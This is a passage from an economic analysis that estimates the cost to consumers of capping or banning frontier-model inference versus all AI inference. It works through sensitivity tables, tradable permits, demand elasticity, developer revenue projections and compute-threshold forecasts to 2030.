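| Size of the cut | Frontier-only cap | Universal cap |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | $60 billion ($8–101 billion) | $323 billion ($263–393 billion) |
| Half, spread evenly | $30 billion ($4–51 billion) | $162 billion ($132–197 billion) |
| Half, least valuable uses first | $15 billion ($2–25 billion) | $81 billion ($66–98 billion) |

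Using the working values, the universal cap costs just over five times as much as the frontier-only cap. Using the combination of values least favourable to the frontier-only cap, the universal cap still costs 2.6 times as much.

Some of the inputs probably overstate the cost of the frontier-only cap. Free users create much of the surplus but little of the revenue, and they mostly get a provider's cheaper models, so the frontier share of surplus is probably below the 75% share of revenue. The estimate of how much value would survive without frontier models also comes from a mix of tasks that includes a lot of programming and unsupervised work. Chatbot users in the March survey mostly did simpler things: 83% looked for information and 54% used AI for writing, while 40% wanted technical help such as coding. If 85% of the value survived for these users, a complete frontier ban would cost them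 $21 billion instead of $60 billion.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which hints that many people could switch easily. Regular use was associated with a median value about $37 a month higher, and a paid subscription with one only $2.90 higher. The subscription figure is what remains after subscribers have paid their fee, so it is less striking than it looks, but it still suggests that consumers gain far more from having AI at all than from having the paid version.

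Adding the companies' profits narrows the gap between the two bans. Suppose language-model companies sell $136 billion of services a year worldwide, four times the $34 billion a quarter assumed earlier, and would lose 66 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales, as Anthropic would. A universal ban would then eliminate $90 billion of profit. A frontier ban would eliminate $67 billion, of which the companies might recover $5 billion if 76% of the blocked use moved to models at a tenth of the price. Including these amounts, the two bans cost about $413 billion and $122 billion, and the ratio falls to 3.4. These totals give profit too much weight because they combine worldwide profit with American users' surplus. They still show that users recover much more of their loss by switching than the companies do.

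### Which input moves the result most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their working values. All the figures are for a complete ban.

| Change | Frontier-only | Universal | Universal ÷ frontier-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 billion | $323 billion | 5.3 |
| Frontier share 16% | $13 billion | $323 billion | 25 |
| Frontier share 97% | $78 billion | $323 billion | 4.1 |
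| Users lose 27% after switching | $37 billion | $323 billion | 8.7 |
| Users lose 57% after switching | $78 billion | $323 billion | 4.1 |
| Other AI worth $80 billion | $60 billion | $263 billion | 4.4 |
| Other AI worth $210 billion | $60 billion | $393 billion | 6.5 |

The frontier share affects the ratio most, though it doesn't change the cost of a universal cap, which covers both frontier and non-frontier models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the price of open ones, which would give closed models 96% of the revenue. But we can infer little from this about which closed models a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover.

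The value of other AI could matter more if ad ranking is worth much more than assumed. If AI accounted for all of Meta's and Google's ad revenue, the same method would value other AI at about $690 billion, and the ratio would be 14. That dollar value is an upper limit, because both companies would still sell ads without AI.

A lower threshold raises the cost of the frontier-only cap because it covers more models and leaves users with worse ones. At 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% frontier share and half of the value surviving, a complete ban on frontier models would cost $82 billion. At 10²⁴ FLOP, with a 95% share and assuming only a fifth of the value survives, it would cost $139 billion, or 43% of the cost of banning all AI.

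How providers ration the remaining AI use can affect the dollar cost of a partial cap more than anything in the table. On the working values, a 10% frontier-only cap costs $6 billion a year if providers cut all uses evenly, and $0.6 billion if they cut the least valuable uses first.

### The same frontier use or the same total computing

So far, both caps have cut the use of frontier models by the same fraction. A government worried about electricity or chips might instead want a given reduction in total computing, by whichever cap costs less. Here is an invented economy with 100 units of AI computing:

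| Use | Model | Computing | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Frontier | 30 | $300 |
| Chat | Frontier | 30 | $60 |
| Translation | Small | 20 | $100 |
| Bulk marketing text | Small | 20 | $10 |

Chat users can move to a small model, which needs a quarter of the computing and gives them 80% of the surplus. The government wants to cut the total to 80 units.

Under a frontier-only cap, the cheapest way to cut 20 units of computing is to move chat to the small model. Moving one unit saves only three-quarters of a unit, so 26.7 units have to move, and chat users lose $10.70. Under a universal cap with tradable permits, each provider needs a permit for every unit of computing and can buy permits from others. Bulk marketing text is worth only 50 cents a unit, so its sellers drop out first, and the same 20-unit cut costs society $10.

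| Policy | Frontier computing | Total computing | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-only cap | 33.3 | 80 | $10.70 |
| Universal cap with tradable permits | 60 | 80 | $10.00 |
| Universal cap that cuts frontier and small models by 44% each | 33.3 | 55.6 | $42.90 |

The last row has the same frontier use as the first but costs four times as much, because small models have so little capacity left that chat users who switch to them crowd out some translation as well as all the marketing text.

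Whenever a frontier-only cap and a universal cap allow the same amount of frontier use, the frontier-only cap permits everything the universal cap does, plus more use of small models. Users can't be worse off with more options, so the frontier-only cap costs no more than the universal one. This assumes that both caps ration frontier use equally well and that the extra use of small models does no harm.

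If two caps allow the same total computing, a universal cap with tradable permits costs no more than a frontier-only cap. Permit trading allows any pattern of use that is possible under the frontier-only cap, and it can also remove low-value uses of small models, which the frontier-only cap doesn't restrict. The saving may be tiny, as in the example, when people can switch to a small model cheaply. If the marketing text had been worth $20, permit holders too would have saved computing by moving chat to a small model, and the two caps would have cost the same.

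The permit result depends on every large user of AI computing taking part, nobody being able to corner the market, and bids matching the value of each use. The last condition is the least likely to hold. A provider's bid depends on the revenue it expects, and most chatbot users pay nothing. If the provider cannot persuade them to pay, it may lose its permits to an advertiser whose use earns more money but is less valuable to people. The permit market could then remove the services with the largest consumer surplus.

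The equal-computing comparison is also the wrong one if the government is worried about what frontier models can do. In the example, the permit market reduces computing by a fifth without reducing frontier inference.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable permits for inference, though to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Their scheme covers companies that use more than a set amount of computing and exempts training. In their model, a company weighs better results against the cost of computing, and having to hold permits raises that cost:

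Use with permits ÷ use without = (a ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Here *a* is the cost of a unit of computing, *b* is the permit price, and *k* describes how quickly errors fall as computing rises. If a permit costs as much as the computing and *k* is 1, the company uses 71% as much computing as before. The number of free permits it receives doesn't appear in the formula, because a company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it. It therefore cuts back as much as a company that had to buy one.

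The model takes the permit price as given and does not solve for the price at which permits sold would equal permits bought. The proposed rule for handing out permits is a bigger problem, because the equal-computing result requires a true cap with a fixed total, and the rule does not fix the total. Each company would receive permits in proportion to its recent computing multiplied by a benchmark for energy per FLOP. As companies used more AI, the government would issue more permits, so total computing could keep growing unless the benchmark fell quickly enough.

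### Why revenue can rise under a cap

A cap makes AI scarcer, so providers can charge more for what remains. Whether their revenue rises depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use changes when the price changes by 1%. If a 10% price rise reduces use by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5 and revenue rises, but if it reduces use by 20%, the elasticity is 2 and revenue falls.

Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, study a subsidy that makes computing cheaper, but their linear demand curve works equally well for a cap that makes it dearer. With the original price and quantity both set to 1 and an elasticity of γ at that point, cutting use by a fraction *c* gives:

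New price = 1 + c ÷ γ

New revenue = (1 − c) × (1 + c ÷ γ)

Revenue is above its old level as long as *c* is smaller than 1 − γ. The table shows revenue after each cut as a percentage of what it was before.

| Elasticity at the original price | 10% cut | 25% cut | 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 108% | 113% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 101% | 98% | 81% |
| 1.2 | 98% | 91% | 71% |
| 3 | 93% | 81% | 58% |

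Even when demand is insensitive to price at first, a deep cut in supply eventually raises the price so much that many customers leave. A ban brings in no revenue at any elasticity.

Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity for AI inference as a whole. The nearest figures that Hull and Sattath found are for renting ordinary cloud computers. One study estimated 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, while more recent studies estimated about 0.5 and between 0.63 and 0.94. The OpenRouter estimates do not settle the question either, because the 0.05 to 0.07 from Aubakirova and colleagues compares models of different quality, and the figure of just over 1 includes customers who only switched to another seller of the same model.

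Some theorists expect demand to be elastic. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) argues that lower prices make new applications worthwhile, so total spending rises as prices fall. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, add that when tokens become cheap, companies redesign their software to let agents reason for longer, remember more and call more tools, so each task takes more computing. A cap would reverse this, and companies would go back to simpler designs and spend less in total. The mechanism is plausible, but Zhang and Zhang's simulation uses the same assumptions as their theory, so it provides no separate evidence.

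Each view may be right over a different period. A company can't rebuild its product in a week, so in the first months of a cap it would mostly pay the higher price. Over a few years it could redesign its software or hire people instead. A rise in revenue after a moderate cap would therefore probably fade.

Customers also differ in how sensitive they are to price. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) suggests that independent developers are very sensitive, consumer chat services moderately so, and companies that have built AI into their products much less so. It predicts that robots and medical systems that need continuous inference will be the least sensitive. The paper gives no measurements for these groups, but the order makes sense because small developers would stop buying first, while a hospital would keep paying. The same cut in supply would raise prices more as customers who cannot easily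 stop buying made up more of the demand.

A cap can raise revenue without making society better off. For example, a cap might remove a quarter of the sales of a service that sells 100 units at $1 each, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a serving cost of $1 a unit.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 75 |
| Price | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Revenue | $100.00 | $112.50 |
| Cost of serving | $100.00 | $75.00 |
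| Profit | $0.00 | $37.50 |
| Consumer surplus | $100.00 | $56.25 |
| Profit and consumer surplus | $100.00 | $93.75 |

Users lose $43.75, but society loses only $6.25, by the *c*² rule. The other $37.50 goes to whoever controls the right to serve users. The estimates for caps that remove the least valuable uses first leave out such transfers, so they understate users' losses. If demand is linear and a cap cuts use by half, users lose 75% of their surplus and society as a whole loses 25%.

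Who receives the transfer depends on how the government sets the cap. If it gives existing providers free permits, their shareholders gain. If it auctions the permits, the money goes to the treasury, which could return it to the public. If it limits the supply of chips, the owners of existing chips can charge more for them. Bornstein and Bedi favour free permits because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. In their model, a company that gets enough free permits is better off than it would be without a cap, so large providers might come to support one.

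A frontier-only cap gives frontier providers less power to raise prices than a universal cap does, because their customers can switch to permitted models. Companies that sell those models would gain customers, and if they were short of chips they could raise their prices too. Frontier providers with a good permitted model would also benefit. Under a universal cap, customers have no uncapped models to switch to, so a moderate cap is more likely to raise the whole industry's revenue while costing users much more.

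## How the two costs change up to 2030

A complete ban on serving frontier models would now cost about a fifth as much as a ban on all AI inference. If the threshold for a frontier model stays at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, that share could rise to more than a third by late 2030, because many ordinary models will have passed the threshold. If the threshold rises with the best models, the share should change much less. If frontier training stops, the share could fall almost to zero.

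### What the developers plan to earn

OpenAI expects its revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) takes these figures from a Financial Times report on a company presentation. Over those five years, OpenAI expects $840 billion in revenue and $856 billion in spending on computing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) lists another $262 billion in spending on everything else, so OpenAI plans to spend $278 billion more than it earns.

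OpenAI gave the presentation privately in July as part of a computing deal, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Sees Burning Through $278 Billion by 2030* (2026). The plan is probably optimistic, because a company seeking computing power has good reason to show suppliers high future sales.

Anthropic projects revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). If its fourth-quarter revenue matches the run rate it gave for October, it will book about $53 billion in 2026. Its revenue would then have to nearly double in both 2027 and 2028 to meet the projection.

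EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) gives a figure of $105 billion for OpenAI's 2027 revenue, which it calls unverified. This fits poorly with the July presentation, which leaves $454 billion for 2027, 2028 and 2029 together. Starting from $105 billion, revenue would have to grow by only 39% in each of the next two years and then jump by 72% in 2030. Growth would be smoother if 2027 revenue were about $85 billion.

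An earlier projection of OpenAI's revenue has so far turned out too low. In April 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected $129 billion in revenue in 2029, up from less than $4 billion in 2024. Battelle (2025) called this a fantasy in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, because revenue would have to double every year. Doubling every year from $4 billion would give $16 billion in 2026, less than half of what OpenAI now expects for that year.

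The $36 billion for 2026 looks plausible. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) reports a run rate of nearly $50 billion in September and an expected $70 billion by the end of the year. But two good years are weak evidence about 2030, when OpenAI would have to add more revenue in one year than it has earned in its whole history.

### How much of the growth needs new models

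Almost all the revenue in these plans would come from models that do not exist yet, because developers replace their models every few months. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on its "ability to continue to develop the most advanced and capable AI models". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core of the business plan as using AI to build better AI.

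It is harder to say how much the companies would earn if their models stopped improving, because competition would quickly push down the price of what they already sell. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which alone would have cut the price only 1.4-fold a year, so most of the decline must have come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins.

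Gomes also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. At the slowest rate, the price would fall by a factor of more than 6,500 in four years, and revenue would stay the same only if customers used that many times as many tokens. The decline would probably slow if developers stopped making new models, but a company that could sell only its 2026 models in 2030 would still have little chance of reaching these projections. Anthropic warns that customers could switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

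Some growth needs only more chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is catching up somewhat. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Tribune reports that Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year ago. The models improved a great deal during that year, so we can't infer from this figure how much spending would have grown without those improvements.

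New models matter less for users' benefits than for the companies' revenue, because users also gain when prices fall. In the surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the total surplus of American chatbot users grew by 89% between 2024 and July 2026. The number of users grew by about 49% and the value per user by about 27%. The increase in users therefore accounts for roughly three-fifths of the growth, although better models must have attracted some of the new users.

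### A fixed threshold catches more models each year

Two groups have forecast how many models will pass a given amount of training compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started from total AI computing, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when a size class ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total.

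Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts by projecting the largest training run from spending, chip performance and training time. The table gives median forecasts for all models released so far, with Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10²⁷ (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10²⁶ (Epoch AI) |
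|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | – | 235 |

Epoch AI also gives a conservative scenario for the end of 2029, with 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and an aggressive one, with 528. It counts only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, and counts a base model and the versions built from it as one model. A cap on inference would therefore cover more products than these totals include.

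Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell inside their intervals. This was an easy test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Newer counts are a better test, and the 33 models above 10²⁵ that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025 fall about halfway between the forecasts of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025.

The forecasts for 10²⁶ are harder to check. Only two models on the mid-2025 list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had numerical estimates above that level. Eight others had no numerical estimate, and some of those may also have passed 10²⁶. xAI released Grok 4 soon afterwards. There appears to be no public count for late 2026. Of the thirteen models sorted earlier, three are likely to be above 10²⁶ and two more might be, but the forecasts also include older models and ones that the table leaves out.

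Developers may also be training fewer giant models than the forecasts assume. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have used a lot of computing power on experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 was trained on a record amount of data, but reviewers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

A chip shortage is not what limits the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s in 2025. At 35% of their maximum speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. If developers decide that larger training runs are worthwhile again, the number of models above this threshold could rise very quickly.

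Large open-weight models would probably be among the next to cross a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the training compute of the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year. If Moonshot increases its training compute at that rate, a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass the threshold after about 13 months. Users would then lose one of their best substitutes for capped models just as the cap spread to more of the models they pay for.

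Most models small enough to run on a home computer would stay below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A model with 27 billion parameters would need about 617 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than 20 times the amount assumed for Qwen3.8 27B. A frontier-only cap with a fixed threshold would therefore eventually cover nearly all commercial language models, but not small models or most specialised AI.

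### A threshold that follows the best model

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year would have at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest model trained by then. Their median is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals ranging from 6 to 35. With a threshold at about a third of the largest model's compute, the median is 6 to 8 a year. A regulator could therefore keep the number of new models subject to the cap fairly steady by setting the threshold as a fraction of the largest model's compute.

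The weakness of this rule is that a single training run can change which models it covers. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, a threshold at a tenth of Grok-3's compute covered six models, including Grok-3 itself. Without Grok-3, the largest model would have been Claude Opus 4, and a threshold at a tenth of its compute would have covered 18. By training Grok-3, xAI would have exempted 13 other models from the cap, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

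### What permitted models will be able to do

A fixed threshold covers more models over time, but the models below it also improve as training becomes more efficient. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed in late 2026 to match a model trained at each threshold in late 2030. The middle column is based on compute needs falling roughly threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, and the outer columns use the ends of Epoch AI's range.

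| Threshold (FLOP) | If compute needs fall 1.8-fold a year | 3-fold | 5.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 7.9 × 10²⁸ |

Grok 4, one of the largest models with a compute estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, the best permitted models of 2030 should therefore be better than today's frontier models at any of the three rates. If it is 10²⁵, they would pass Grok 4's level at the middle rate but not at the slowest.

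Permitted models could still fall further behind the frontier, because frontier developers use the same better algorithms and also train with more compute. If *F* is the compute of the largest model, *T* the threshold, *g* the yearly growth in the largest model's compute and *a* the yearly gain in efficiency, the lag is:

Lag in years = log(*F* ÷ *T*) ÷ log(*g* × *a*)

With *F* at 5 × 10²⁶, *T* at 10²⁶, *g* at 4.6 and *a* at 3, permitted models are now about seven months behind, which roughly matches the measured lags of four to eight months. After four more years of the same growth, the largest model would have used 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the lag would be nearly three years. If the largest model's compute only doubled each year, the lag would still grow to about two and a half years.

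Even a three-year lag need not be disastrous for short work that a person checks. If workers with frontier models keep getting faster at the rate Merali measured, in 2030 they will finish about 2.5 tasks in the time an unaided worker needs for one. Workers with models three years older would finish about 2.0, which is 63% of the gain over working unaided. Users who rely on models to do long tasks unsupervised would presumably lose far more.

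### Small models that learn from large ones

The estimates above assume that permitted models keep improving at the same rate whatever happens at the frontier. Some of that improvement comes from distillation, so if a cap also slowed frontier training, developers of small models would have weaker models to distill from.

A ban on serving frontier models could easily slow their training, because sales help pay for it. If a ban removed 75% of OpenAI's planned revenue from 2027 to 2030, the company would lose about $600 billion in sales, more than twice the shortfall it already expects. Lower serving costs would offset part of that loss. Investors might cover some of the rest, but probably not for models that nobody could buy.

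There is little evidence of how much distillation takes place. The customers who broke Anthropic's terms probably include other AI developers training on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). If such developers accounted for a tenth of the roughly $2 billion those customers spent, they paid about $200 million. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, that would buy at most 5 trillion tokens, about a sixth as many as Z.ai used to train GLM-5. Companies can also distil their own models without paying anyone, so sales figures would not include that distillation.

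Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the main argument that small models would keep improving anyway. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. About half would have been possible even if each project had been limited to the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, or to eight H100s. The experiments behind the Transformer, the basic design of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2.5 million times less than a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

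Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to check that an idea also helps large models. They also leave out closed models and the training that follows pre-training, which includes much of the recent work on reasoning. And he counts innovations without weighing their importance, so the half that needed more computing could have produced most of the progress. But the figures may also overstate how much computing the innovations needed, because researchers with less of it would have found less demanding ways to test their ideas.

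The computing used in such experiments is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. That is far below a threshold of 10²⁶, so a ban on frontier training alone would leave researchers free to do most of this work. Permitted models might improve more slowly without frontier models to learn from, but those trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would still match Grok 4 by late 2030 if efficiency rose about 1.5-fold a year.

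### Three scenarios for 2030

The three scenarios compare complete bans in late 2030. In the first, the threshold is fixed, and frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In the second, the threshold moves, and frontier models are those trained with at least a fifth of the largest model's compute. That threshold would also be about 10²⁶ FLOP today if the largest model used 5 × 10²⁶. In the third, governments stop all training above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 but let companies keep serving existing models until an inference ban begins.

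All the inputs for 2030 are assumptions. The number of American chatbot users grows by half. The value per user doubles if frontier models keep improving and stays the same if frontier training stops. The annual surplus from chatbots therefore rises from $183 billion to $549 billion with continued progress, or to $275 billion without it. The surplus from other AI grows by half in every scenario, from $140 billion to $210 billion.

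With a fixed threshold, users would still have models at least as good as today's best, so they should get about as much value per person as they do now. A frontier ban would therefore cost them the value added since 2026, which is about $274 billion ($549 billion minus $275 billion). With a moving threshold, permitted models would stay about seven months behind the frontier, so the calculation still uses today's frontier share of 75% and loss of 44% after switching.

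If frontier training stops, permitted models should catch up with the old frontier models before 2030. The estimate assumes that the old frontier models still provide a tenth of the surplus, mostly because people keep using them out of habit, and that users would lose a tenth of that share by switching.

| Scenario | Frontier share | Frontier-only ban | Universal ban | Frontier-only ÷ universal |
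|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 75% | $60 billion | $323 billion | 19% |
| 2030, fixed threshold | 95% | $275 billion | $759 billion | 36% |
| 2030, moving threshold | 75% | $181 billion | $759 billion | 24% |
| 2030, frontier training stopped | 10% | $3 billion | $485 billion | 1% |

The last row leaves out the cost of stopping frontier training, which is $275 billion a year by 2030 on these assumptions. The frontier-only ban is cheap in that scenario only because users have already lost the better models. If a frontier-only ban on inference caused the halt in training by cutting off developers' revenue, the full cost would be about the same as with a fixed threshold. The full cost would be higher if permitted models improved more slowly without frontier models to learn from. If permitted models were still as far behind the old frontier models as they are now, the inference ban alone would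 cost $91 billion instead of $3 billion.

Like today's $60 billion, the $181 billion estimate for a moving threshold may be too high because most chatbot users do fairly simple things. If users kept 85% of the value after switching to models below the threshold, the ban would cost $62 billion.

How much more useful AI becomes affects costs most when the threshold is fixed. If the value per user grew only as fast as it did between 2024 and July 2026, it would rise by about 60% in four years instead of doubling. A frontier-only ban would then cost $165 billion with a fixed threshold and $145 billion with a moving one. If the value per user tripled, the costs would be $549 billion and $272 billion, respectively. The faster frontier models improve, the more users would save if a government raised the threshold, but it would also be allowing more capable models.
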